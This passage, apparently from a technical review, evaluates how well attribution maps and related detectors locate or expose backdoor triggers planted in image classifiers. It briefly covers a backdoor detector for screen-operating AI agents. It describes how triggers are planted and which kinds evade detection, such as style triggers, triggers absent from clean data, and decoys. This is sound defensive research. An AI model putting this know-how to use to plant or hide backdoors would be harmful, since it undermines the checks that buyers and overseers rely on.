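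It helped them that the cue, the background, was large, easy to name and visible in every photograph. It also helped that half of the answers they saw were wrong, which gave them examples of the model following the background instead of the animal. No method helped in another experiment, where a network confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there, and the highlighted parts look much alike in the two foxes. A map could likewise highlight the face of a road sign without showing whether the network is using the lettering or a faint mark printed over it. Explanations based on concepts instead of pixels don't obviously solve this. *VisionLogic* (2025) repeated the design with three concept-based methods, and in one of its scenarios the best of them did not quite match the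 result without any explanation.

Experts have found real cues too. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, detailed maps of tissue images helped uncover hidden biases in the data. *Attention IoU* (2025) used maps of celebrity photographs to show that a classifier linked blond hair with being male or female in a way the dataset's labels didn't account for. An unusual map doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, however. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that it may reflect valid medical reasoning that the model rarely needs, so a specialist often has to decide which it is.

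All of these people had images that contained the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) examined mistakes on images without it. A network trained to tell sheep from cows, using training images with a patch on the sheep, often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't show the cause of such a mistake because the patch wasn't in the image. Tracing the mistake back to the pixels of the training images did reveal the patch, but a buyer rarely has those images.

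Recent user studies give little reason to expect more from human readers. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that doctors generally like attribution maps. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added to the prediction. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% changed for the worse. This evidence is indirect, because the neurosurgeons were diagnosing patients, not checking the model.

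Two other studies examined whether people notice a biased model, though not with image maps. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which tested 818 non-experts, found that showing attribution scores as explicit values helped people detect bias. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether persuasive extras in an explanation could make people accept a discriminatory model and, according to its title, they can. This is a reason for buyers to compute the explanations independently rather than rely on a supplier's presentation.

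In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could identify deliberately planted triggers from pictures that can be generated without a triggered image. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet network, including a smiley patch, the presence of a fork, and a restyling of the whole photograph to look like jaguar fur. They then used nine methods to generate pictures meant to bring out the planted behaviour, and asked 1,000 people to pick the right trigger from eight options, a list that a real buyer would not have. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best single methods, people did much better but still succeeded less than half the time, and no method helped them recognise the restyled images.

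## Locating a trigger that is present in the image

Sometimes a checker already has an image that sets off the planted behaviour, such as a photograph of a stop sign that a car mistook for a speed-limit sign. The checker then needs to find which part of the image caused the mistake. Unlike in the inactive-unit case, the units that carry the backdoor are active for this image, so an attribution map could show the trigger. Researchers can measure whether it does because they plant the triggers themselves and know their locations.

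### What a planted trigger settles

Most tests of attribution maps have no correct answer to compare the map with. Some researchers ask people to draw a box around the object in a photograph, but the network may be using the background. Others remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls, but removing pixels produces images unlike any in the training data.

A planted trigger avoids both problems. Lin and colleagues show a photograph of a harvester that a network labels correctly. When a yellow square is added in the corner, the network labels the photograph "tench", a kind of fish. The two images differ only in the square, so the square must have caused the change, but one attribution map of the second image highlighted some hay.

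The whole trigger may not be the right region to score a map against, though, because the network may need only part of the trigger. In one example, Lin and colleagues replaced nearly all of a small trigger with the original pixels, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, still gave the attacker's label. A map that marked only the remaining pixels would correctly show what the network used but would get a poor score.

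A backdoor can also depend on the rest of the image. In one that Casper and colleagues planted, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. They wanted the star to work only on wallets, so they also trained the network on images of other objects that had the star but kept their correct labels. The network therefore has to recognise both the wallet and the star, and a good map should highlight both, but their scoring counts only the star as correct.

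The network may also respond to patterns that nobody planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) splits a network into a feature extractor φ and a final classifier g, so that f(x) = g(φ(x)). The planted trigger moves φ(x) into a region where g outputs the attacker's class, and any other change to the image that moves φ(x) into that region has the same effect. If a yellow flower pushes φ(x) part of the way there, a map that highlights the flower is correct. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this ambiguity by repeatedly searching, during training, for other patterns that set off the backdoor and training the network not to respond to them.

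The approach works best for a trigger that covers a small area and for a network that classifies whole images. Reese and colleagues note that attribution may not suit object detection or image segmentation, where triggers usually don't show up as clear anomalies in the maps.

### Box overlap and recovery

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet networks based on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half had one target class and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and was either fixed in the bottom right corner or placed randomly. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

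The tests covered plain gradients, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, which divides the image into a fixed grid and changes one group of pixels at a time. They didn't include Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) or Integrated Gradients.

To score a map, they smoothed it, ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. They then calculated two main scores:

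- Overlap (usually called intersection over union) is the area inside both the detected box and the true box, divided by the area inside either of them.
- The recovery rate is the share of images that get their true label back when the pixels in the detected box are replaced with those of the original image.

Overlap strictly penalises small errors in position. For a 20×20-pixel trigger, a detected box of the right size that lies 5 pixels too far up and 5 too far left has an overlap of 225/575, or 0.39. The recovery rate is lenient in one respect, since a box around the whole image would restore the original completely and score 100%. A high recovery rate therefore means little unless the overlap is also known.

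These are the recovery rates for triggers in the corner:

| Network and method | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| VGG-16, LIME | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50, plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, LIME | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On VGG-16, both methods did worse as the trigger grew. Lin and colleagues found that this network's plain gradient maps marked only the area around the edges of a large trigger. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient did better with larger triggers. The trigger's position also mattered. When it could be anywhere, the plain gradient on VGG-16 still had a recovery rate of 0.84 at 60 pixels.

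Lin and colleagues conclude that the methods detect large triggers poorly, partly because of a third score, the share of the image that still differs from the original after the repair. This share rises with trigger size, but it would rise even if the maps located large and small triggers equally well. A 20-pixel trigger covers 0.8% of a 224-by-224-pixel image and a 60-pixel trigger covers 7.2%, so missing half of each would leave 0.4% and 3.6% of the image altered.

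LIME had the best recovery rate on eight of the 18 single-target networks and 14 of the 18 multiple-target ones, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that it can reveal the entire trigger. However, for shape triggers in the corner, LIME recovered every image on all three networks with an overlap of only 0.17 or 0.18. If its box contained the whole trigger, the box was nearly six times the trigger's size. LIME scores whole regions of the image, so trigger and background in the same region get a single score. A checker can still cover smaller parts of the box to see which of them changes the label, but the box itself doesn't show where the trigger ends.

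Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the network. Its recovery rate on the single-target networks averaged 0.88 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for VGG-16. Its box covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small area inside the trigger on VGG-16.

Some of the other differences probably come from the scoring. If a map correctly marks a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner but also has one bright speck 100 pixels up and to the left, the rectangle around both grows to about 120 by 120 pixels and the overlap falls to 0.03. Smoothing removes some specks, but a few stray pixels can still greatly lower a noisy method's score.

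Some of the rates are also based on very few images. Lin and colleagues sampled 100 photographs and kept those that the network classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. For shape triggers in random positions on VGG-16, all seven recovery rates are multiples of a quarter, which suggests that as few as four images were left. The corresponding rates for ResNet-50 are multiples of a seventh, which suggests as few as seven.

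### Restoring the highest-scoring pixels

BackX, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compares nine attribution methods on visible and invisible triggers. It replaces each map's highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean image, so it doesn't need a box around the trigger.

Suppose a trigger has 400 pixels and the researchers replace the 400 highest-scoring pixels of each map. If 300 of them lie in the trigger for one map and 100 for another, the maps have located 75% and 25% of the trigger. A stray bright pixel takes up only one of the 400 places, whereas in the box test it could ruin the result. The test also works for a trigger with no visible outline, because it needs only the clean and altered images.

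Yang and colleagues found that more visible triggers can be harder to identify. That seems backwards, but saturation could explain it. As an illustration, take a trigger of 20 pixels with brightness t₁ to t₂₀, and suppose that it adds

10 · min(1, (t₁ + … + t₂₀)/5)

to the logit of the attacker's class. A faint trigger with a brightness of 0.2 in every pixel adds 8, and the slope for each pixel is 2. A bright trigger with a brightness of 1 adds the full 10, but its slopes are all zero because the sum is far above the limit. A plain gradient map would show the faint trigger and miss the bright one. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would find both, giving each pixel 0.4 in the faint trigger and 0.5 in the bright one.

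Restoring pixels has the same problem. Each restored pixel of the faint trigger lowers the logit by 0.4, while the first 15 restored pixels of the bright trigger make no difference. So even when a map finds three quarters of a bright trigger, restoring those pixels can leave the backdoor working. This might also explain some of the low recovery rates that Lin and colleagues found for large triggers. The result is less worrying for a checker than it sounds, because a person has a good chance of spotting such a visible trigger without a map.

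The ranking of methods also depends on the settings. Yang and colleagues found that absolute values and logits help some methods more than others, so a comparison that uses the same settings for every method will favour some of them.

### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

A trigger usually has visible edges, and some attribution methods highlight edges whatever the network has learned. Casper and colleagues therefore compared 16 attribution methods with a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. If a method can't locate the trigger better than the edge detector, its map adds little information to the original image.

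Casper and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 containing the same backdoors. Of the 12 backdoors in their main study, four are triggered by a patch, four by a change in the style of the whole image and four by an everyday object in the photograph. The comparison with the edge detector covers only the patches, which are 64 pixels wide and show a smiley, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry. During training, they pasted the patches in random positions, varied their colours and blurred their edges so that the network wouldn't simply learn to respond to a sharp border.

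Each of 100 images had a mask with a 1 for every pixel in the trigger and a 0 elsewhere, and each attribution map was scored by its correlation with the mask. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and a sampling version of the Shapley value were somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The other ten methods, including LRP, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and DeConvNet, were not.

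This is a poor result, since the methods were given images that contained the trigger. But the score may have disadvantaged some of them. Suppose half of the trigger's pixels have an attribution of +1, the other half have −1, and the rest of the image has zero. The map outlines the trigger perfectly, yet its correlation with the mask is zero because the positive and negative attributions cancel. With absolute values, the correlation would be 1. Casper and colleagues used the library Captum, whose plain gradient function takes absolute values by default, while its Integrated Gradients function keeps the signs. This may partly explain why plain gradients did better.

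A map that marks only part of the trigger also scores badly. If it highlights a tenth of the pixels in a 64-pixel patch and nothing else in the image, the correlation is about 0.30, even though a person could easily find the patch from the map.

### Pruning the network for one image

Many units in a network respond to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both fox fur and heart symbols, a map for a photograph of a fox with a heart on it may spread the score over both. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the maps by removing the connections that aren't needed for the image being explained before computing the map.

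It first makes many variants of the image by cropping it, hiding random sections and changing the colours. It runs them through the network and records the inputs X and outputs Y of every layer. For each layer it then looks for new weights W that minimise

‖WX − Y‖²

while allowing only a set share of the weights to differ from zero. The pruned layer does nearly the same as the original for this image and its variants, though it may behave quite differently for others. In the last layers of a ResNet-50, SPADE can remove 95% or more of the weights.

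Soltani Moakhar and colleagues planted backdoors in a ResNet-50 in the same way as Casper and colleagues, using four emoji patches. They scored each map by its AUC, which here is the probability that a random pixel in the trigger scores higher than one outside it. Over 111 test images, the average for ten methods rose from 91.0% to 96.6%. LRP improved from 90.8% to 99.2%, the highest final score, and Integrated Gradients improved from 89.6% to 96.1%. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM improved little because they already scored 95.7% and 98.0%.

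LRP's improvement in AUC from 90.8% to 99.2% is larger than it may seem. A patch 64 pixels wide covers 8% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so even a small share of the pixels outside it can take up much of the top of the ranking. Suppose the scores inside and outside the patch follow bell curves of equal width, and a checker highlights the top 8% of pixels. About 55% of the highlighted pixels would lie in the trigger at the lower AUC, and about 87% at the higher one.

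For these results, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues chose how much to prune in each layer by trying different levels on backdoored networks with known triggers and keeping those that gave the best AUC. A checker may not have such networks. The researchers tuned the levels separately for each attribution method, while the unpruned maps got no tuning. The chosen levels carried over to a different set of patches and also helped on ordinary images. For the ordinary images, the researchers added pixels to a blank image in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original network regained its confidence. A faster version of SPADE raised LRP's score on this test from 46.3% to 52.9%, but lowered LIME's from 73.2% to 65.4%.

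The full version takes over 16 minutes per image and the faster one about 23 seconds, or 3 seconds when it processes images in batches. Both are fast enough for investigating a single suspicious photograph. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues think pruning helps because it separates the different things a unit responds to, but they say this needs more evidence.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main methods. The figures for Lin and colleagues are averages over their 18 single-target networks, and the last two columns give the AUC on Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' ResNet-50. A dash means the study didn't test the method. BackX isn't included because it uses different scores.

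| Method | Overlap (Lin) | Recovery (Lin) | Compared with an edge detector (Casper) | AUC, original network | AUC, pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 | Somewhat better | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Gradient times input | – | – | No better | 85.4% | 95.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | – | – | No better | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| LRP | – | – | No better | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.49 | 0.73 | No better | 95.7% | 97.1% |
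| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | No better | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | Somewhat better | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | Consistently better | 88.3% | 95.4% |

Guided Grad-CAM has the best overlap and the best AUC on the original network, but it doesn't beat the edge detector. Occlusion beats the edge detector but has the worst recovery rate and one of the lowest AUCs.

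The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement. Casper and colleagues and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues both planted patches in a ResNet-50 by the same procedure, and the second team also used Captum for every method except LRP. The first team found few signs of success, while the second called the methods fairly accurate even before pruning. Both can be right, because two metrics can rate the same attribution map very differently. For example, suppose eight pixels in a 100-pixel image form the trigger and score 2 each, while 90 of the others score 1 and the last two score 20. A trigger pixel outranks 90 of the 92 pixels outside the trigger, so the AUC is 98%. But the correlation with the trigger mask is only 0.06, because the two extreme scores dominate it.

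A person looking at this map would see two bright dots in the wrong place and, at most, a faint patch. The correlation is therefore closer to what a person can see in the unprocessed scores, while the AUC reflects the information that good processing could recover from them. Capping the highest scores, as Smilkov and colleagues do, would make the patch much easier to see.

The AUROC scores of Denain and Steinhardt don't belong in this comparison, because they measure how well a method ranks whole images rather than pixels.

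Two scores can diverge widely within one study, as they do in *IDEA* (2026), which presents a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate a computer's screen. The detector also marks the screen region it identifies as responsible. When a pop-up was the trigger and the detector correctly raised an alarm, the centre of the marked region lay inside the pop-up 99.3% of the time, but the overlap averaged 0.16 and never exceeded 0.5. *IDEA* recommends treating the region as a pointer for the operator, which is probably also the best way to use an attribution map. However, the pointer was unreliable for one family of triggers, with the centre in the right place only 49.4% of the time.

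The triggers in Lin and colleagues' single-target networks were also plain grey squares, which give a convolutional network little to detect except their borders. Casper and colleagues used small pictures with blurred borders, so a method that marks edges would do better on the grey squares than on the pictures.

Differences in settings probably explain the conflicting results for occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the image. If the patch is 20 pixels wide and the trigger is 60, the patch covers at most a ninth of the trigger at a time. The rest may be enough to keep the backdoor working, so the output hardly changes and the map doesn't highlight the trigger. A patch about as large as the trigger would find it easily. Lin and colleagues used default settings and found that occlusion recovered only 9% of images on VGG-16 with a randomly placed 60-pixel trigger. They also note that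 occlusion and feature ablation do better with triggers in the corner, since both divide the image in a fixed way that may not line up with a trigger elsewhere. Trying several patch sizes would help a checker who doesn't know the trigger's size.

LRP's settings include the rules used in each layer. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues took their LRP from a separate implementation, so the two studies may have tested different versions. Together they provide little evidence about LRP, which BackX left out.

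With so many choices, researchers can also end up with the result they prefer. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* how people can exploit this freedom when they evaluate explanations. They point out that researchers usually copy their settings from similar studies, since there is no correct answer to check the settings against. A planted trigger supplies most of that answer, but researchers must still choose whether to measure overlap, correlation or ranking.

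A high score in the table also doesn't prove that a map depends on the backdoor. Guided Backprop has an AUC of 95.7%, but it might highlight an emoji's edges in a clean network too. A checker can test this by computing the map for the same image on a clean network, if one is available. Covering the highlighted region is simpler, but less conclusive than the recovery test of Lin and colleagues. They could restore the original pixels, while a checker has to replace them with something else, which may itself change the label.

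### Pictures of triggers made without a triggered image

Casper and colleagues asked 1,000 people to match triggers with pictures made by feature synthesis tools, which need no triggered image. The simplest kind, feature visualisation, adjusts an image until the logit for a chosen class is as high as possible. Another kind optimises a patch so that the network gives photographs the chosen label when the patch is pasted onto them. The results often look like coloured noise, so a third kind, robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts values inside an image generator instead of the pixels. The generator has learned to draw natural images, so the patch is more likely to look like an object.

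Casper and colleagues added a tool called SNAFUE, which starts from such patches and searches 265,457 natural images for ones that produce similar activations in the network. It then keeps the ten that most effectively change the network's answer. This gives the checker real photographs, which are easier to describe than generated ones.

Robust feature-level adversaries were the most helpful tool. People who saw their pictures picked the right trigger out of eight options 47% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw the pictures from all nine tools. Results varied widely between triggers. With the best single tool, 98% of people recognised a fork, but only 10% recognised the strawberry patch. A backdoor's strength did not reliably predict how easily people found it, as the strawberry worked on 92% of images and the fork on 31%.

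Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis is more useful for debugging than attribution because it achieves more with less information. Synthesis does need less information, but their experiments can't show which is more useful, because they scored synthesis by how often people chose the right answer from a list and attribution by its correlation with a mask. They didn't show people the attribution maps, which were laid over images where the smiley was visible. They also helped the synthesis tools by aiming them at the attacker's target class. A buyer who doesn't know that class would have to run the tools for all 1,000 classes and judge thousands of pictures, most of them for classes with no backdoor.

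Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results of a contest with two tasks in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One task was to beat the 49% on the same 12 backdoors. The other was to identify four further triggers in the network that the organisers had kept secret. These were everyday objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and they worked on only 18% to 40% of images.

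Yun and colleagues set a new record on the first task and found all four secret triggers. They trained an image generator to produce patches that make the network predict the attacker's class without resembling that class. They also looked at which classes the backdoored network confuses more often than a clean network does, for clues to what the trigger looks like.

Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, also found all four, and it produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the suspect network's activations. Like TCAV, it then measures how strongly a class's score responds to that concept, but it needs no example images. It ranks words by how much more strongly the suspect network responds to them than a clean network does, in order to separate the trigger from normal features of the class. A language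 model listed terms related to each ImageNet class, so no person had to guess the trigger. But a trigger with no good name would be missing from the list.

Two other entries found three of the four triggers, and SNAFUE found one. Four of the five entries identified the chair, the weakest backdoor. These results are much better than those of 2023, and they suggest that someone who has a suspect network and knows which class to examine can often identify a trigger that is an ordinary object. However, both entries that found all four triggers compared the suspect network with a clean one, which a buyer may not have.

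Casper, Yun and colleagues say that across the two studies, several methods helped people find all the patches and objects, but none reliably revealed a style such as jaguar fur or wood grain. They suggest that style triggers may be very hard to interpret with current techniques, or that people may be unable to recognise them from pictures.

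## Detectors built on attribution maps

Several research groups have used attribution maps as data for automatic tests, because a program can compare thousands of maps, far more than the few dozen a person can study. Some of these detectors score pixels, as the maps in earlier sections do. Others score a network's internal units or a set of trusted examples, which their designers also call "attribution".

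### Clustering the maps of many images

If a model recognises the same class in two different ways, its maps for that class should fall into two groups, even if every label is correct. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, built a method on this idea. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) The method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

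1. Compute a Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to each other, and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Show a person the groups that stand clearly apart.

Spectral clustering treats the maps as points joined by links, where the strength of a link is the similarity of two maps. If A is the table of link strengths and D holds each map's total, the method computes the eigenvalues of

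L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

A group of maps with no links to the others adds an eigenvalue of zero, and a weakly linked group adds a small one. Suppose four maps form two pairs, with a link strength of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91, and the jump after the second value indicates two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images. Their classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that isn't a neural network, but LRP works on it too. The maps formed four groups. In one, the model used the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, it used a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. One of these two groups held upright photographs and the other wide ones. Cutting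 out the tag greatly weakened the model's prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained for the same task ignored the tag but had a different fault. It needed square images, so the software padded the edges of the photographs. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this, and only the clustering revealed it. This is good evidence for automation, since they knew LRP very well.

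### Ranking a thousand classes

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too many to inspect the eigenvalues of each by hand. They scored each class by how far apart its clusters were relative to the spread within each cluster. In a VGG-16 network, "laptop" stood out because of a large cluster of almost identical pictures. Other classes had clusters of garbage trucks with the same watermark, stoles on mannequins, and cartons with Chinese characters across the image.

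They then checked the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by hand. A high score was a strong sign of an artefact, but a low score didn't rule one out. The clearest cluster didn't always show a fault either. For "swimming trunks", the two clearest clusters seemed to contain good examples, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, seemed to reflect a spurious cue.

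The method can also miss a cue that a network has learned. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with 20% of the images of one digit in colour. Most of the networks that had learned the colour had clearly separated maps. The network trained with coloured 8s had also learned the colour, since it often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its score was close to zero.

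Once the clustering has identified images with an artefact, the model's owner can try to remove its influence. One way is to add the artefact to images of other classes and continue training, so that it no longer predicts the label. This helped a great deal with a pattern of puzzle pieces that the network associated with jigsaws. When the researchers put the pattern on every test image, accuracy collapsed in a network that had only had ordinary extra training, but recovered to about 50% in the treated one. For the garbage-truck watermark, the treatment made little difference. The other way needs no retraining. It inserts a step that changes a layer's activations a to

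a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where v is the direction that represents the artefact, with length 1, and z is the average for images without it. This sets every image to the same value along v and leaves the other directions alone.

### Why the cue must be in the data

The horse tag is the strongest evidence that LRP can find hidden faults, because it was found without anyone specifying what to look for. But the tag appeared in one horse photograph in five, so hundreds of photographs could yield dozens of similar maps. Anders and colleagues point out that a backdoor's trigger is usually absent from the data after training. If the units that carry the backdoor are inactive for all the buyer's images, clustering the maps of those images cannot reveal it.

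A buyer who also receives the poisoned training data is much better off, but may not need maps. Anders and colleagues put a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels on small photographs in two ways. To create a spurious cue, they added it to 25% of the aeroplanes. To create a backdoor, they added it to 10% of all images and relabelled those as aeroplanes. They then scored each image labelled "airplane" by

((a(x) − ā)·v)²

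where a(x) is the network's list of hidden activations, ā is the average list for the class, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. This score separated the backdoored images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but did hardly better than chance on the spurious cue. The likely reason is that a relabelled ship still looks like a ship to most of the network and stands out among aeroplanes, while an aeroplane with a patch is still an aeroplane. The perfect score therefore belongs to hidden activations, and says nothing about how well LRP maps would reveal a backdoor. Both networks were also poor classifiers, with less than 50% accuracy on clean images.

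Høyheim and colleagues clustered attributions to find a backdoor in the network-traffic experiment where 1% of the records contained the trigger. In a second experiment, they used a trigger with two values instead of one, a highest time-to-live of 66 and a lowest of 61. The clustering again produced a suspicious group, but 430 of the 3,573 triggered records that the network classified as harmless ended up in the main group, compared with only three of 3,236 for the one-value trigger. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that the method may be less robust when a trigger uses several features.

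They also removed both backdoors without retraining, by deleting weights that the suspicious group often used between the trigger features and the first hidden layer. The network then detected 91% of malicious records with the one-value trigger, up from 5%, and 90% of those with the two-value trigger, up from 0%. Accuracy on clean records hardly changed. However, the method can't distinguish a backdoor from a feature that the network accidentally relies on too heavily, so an analyst has to decide whether the suspicious feature makes sense.

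### Moving or covering the highlighted region

A detector that tests inputs doesn't need to find the trigger in advance, because it examines each image as it arrives. Chou, Tramer and Pellegrino designed *SentiNet* (2018) for attacks that occupy a small connected part of the image (localised) and work on any image (universal). It covers both backdoor triggers and patches that fool an ordinary network, and it requires no retraining or knowledge of the attack. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) describes how *SentiNet* uses Grad-CAM to select a region, tests that region on other images, and rejects the input if the wrong answer persists.

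Suppose a network classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign, and Grad-CAM highlights the sticker. The detector then pastes the sticker onto 100 pictures of other signs. If the network classifies 90 of them as speed-limit signs, the sticker controls the answer almost regardless of what surrounds it. The detector uses the map only to choose which region to test, and gets its evidence from running the network again on the altered pictures.

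The program should also paste random noise in the same places as a control, because a large enough patch of anything can hide the object underneath and change the label. Ordinary objects can also change the label when pasted onto other images. A network might reasonably label a photograph of a car "dog" if a dog's head is pasted onto it, so a threshold that catches every trigger could also reject clean images.

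Februus, which Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe published in 2020, also selects a region with Grad-CAM, but removes it and repaints the gap before the network classifies the image. The system can then keep working instead of rejecting the input, but if Februus selects the wrong region, it may remove part of the object itself.

Both methods inherit the weaknesses of Grad-CAM, which located triggers far less reliably on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 in tests by Lin and colleagues. Both also need a region to move or cover, and neither a sepia filter nor the sandal that a poisoned network called a sneaker has one. Transplanting can also fail when a trigger works on only one class. Casper and colleagues' green star worked only on wallets, so it would look harmless when pasted onto pictures of dogs and cars. Covering the star would still work if the map found it.

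### Triggers that depend on their surroundings

Kumari and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients and similar path methods miss such dependence because they score each pixel separately. In their example, a patch in the top right corner makes a network label a tree as a forest, but the same patch in the bottom right corner has no effect. The path methods highlight the patch in both places, so a defence that relied on them would raise a false alarm over the harmless one. An attacker could exploit this by scattering decoys.

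Their method, Xplain, changes the images along the path from the baseline x₀ to the input x. It uses

p = x₀ + α(x₀ + α(x − x₀ + g)), where g = x + n·x

and n is random noise. As in Integrated Gradients, it averages the slopes at these images and multiplies the average by (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ). The noise is meant to keep the slopes from fading to zero when the output saturates, and the second x₀ to make the choice of baseline matter less.

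The formula doesn't fully achieve the second aim, because Xplain keeps the factor (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) and so still can't highlight a black trigger when the baseline is black. With that baseline, p also simplifies to α²(2 + n)x, so the path ends at a noisy image about twice as bright as the real one, and a network may behave quite differently there.

The decoy experiments are more persuasive. Kumari and colleagues trained a network in which one patch triggered the backdoor 98.35% of the time and a decoy triggered it 0.02% of the time. When an image contained both, methods other than Xplain gave the decoy too much weight. In another network, two patches triggered the backdoor 98.94% of the time together, but only 2.42% and 3.39% of the time separately. Only Xplain correctly gave little importance to a single patch.

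These are judgements by eye, without a detection rate. It is also unclear that the fault lies in scoring pixels separately. Take a toy model with two patches, t₁ and t₂:

f(t₁, t₂) = 10·ReLU(t₁ + t₂ − 1)

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to a lone patch and 5 to each patch when both are present, as it should. A trained network may recognise a decoy and then cancel its effect through other units, and the choice of attribution method would matter more in such a network. Xplain needs an image that contains the trigger, so it could improve the first step of a detector like SentiNet but can't check a model from clean images.

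### Scoring internal units

A buyer with only clean images can use NeuronInspect, which Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava introduced in 2019. It computes attribution maps of clean images for every class the network can predict, then measures how sparse and smooth the maps are and how consistent they are across images. It flags a class whose maps are unusual on these measures as the suspected target of a backdoor. The method could work only if the backdoor's units are at least partly active on clean images.

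Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, go further by changing the network's activations. Their attributions belong to units in the last hidden layer, so they don't produce a map of the image. "Counterfactual" means that they explain a class the network did not choose, for instance how much each unit supports "speed limit" when the network has correctly answered "stop". The method works like this:

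1. For each class, average the units' attributions over a few clean images and rank the units.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked unit, raise more and more of them to twice the highest activation found in the layer.
3. Record how the network's accuracy on the clean images falls.
4. Give the curves for all classes to a second network, which decides whether the model has a backdoor.

If a few units carry the backdoor, exciting them should make the model assign many images to the attacker's class, so accuracy should drop more sharply than in a clean model. Sikka and colleagues found that the units responsible for a trigger often respond to ordinary features of the target class too, so clean images can reveal them. In the first poisoned two-pixel model, the extra unit is completely off, so its gradient times activation would be zero. But if the program excited it anyway, raising its output from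 0 to 1 would add 10 to the score.

The tests covered nearly 4,000 models, half of them with backdoors. One set consisted of digit classifiers and the others came from the first three rounds of the TrojAI programme. The table gives the AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones. Cassandra looks for changes that fool a network on almost any image, and Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest trigger for each class.

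| Method | Digits | TrojAI round 1 | TrojAI round 2 | TrojAI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual attributions | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The advantage over Cassandra is large only in the second round, which introduced colour filters, many more network designs and backdoors that affect only some classes. In that round, the AUC was 0.83 for polygon triggers and 0.65 for filters. It was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two and 0.55 when it worked on one, which is all an attacker would need to make a network misread only stop signs.

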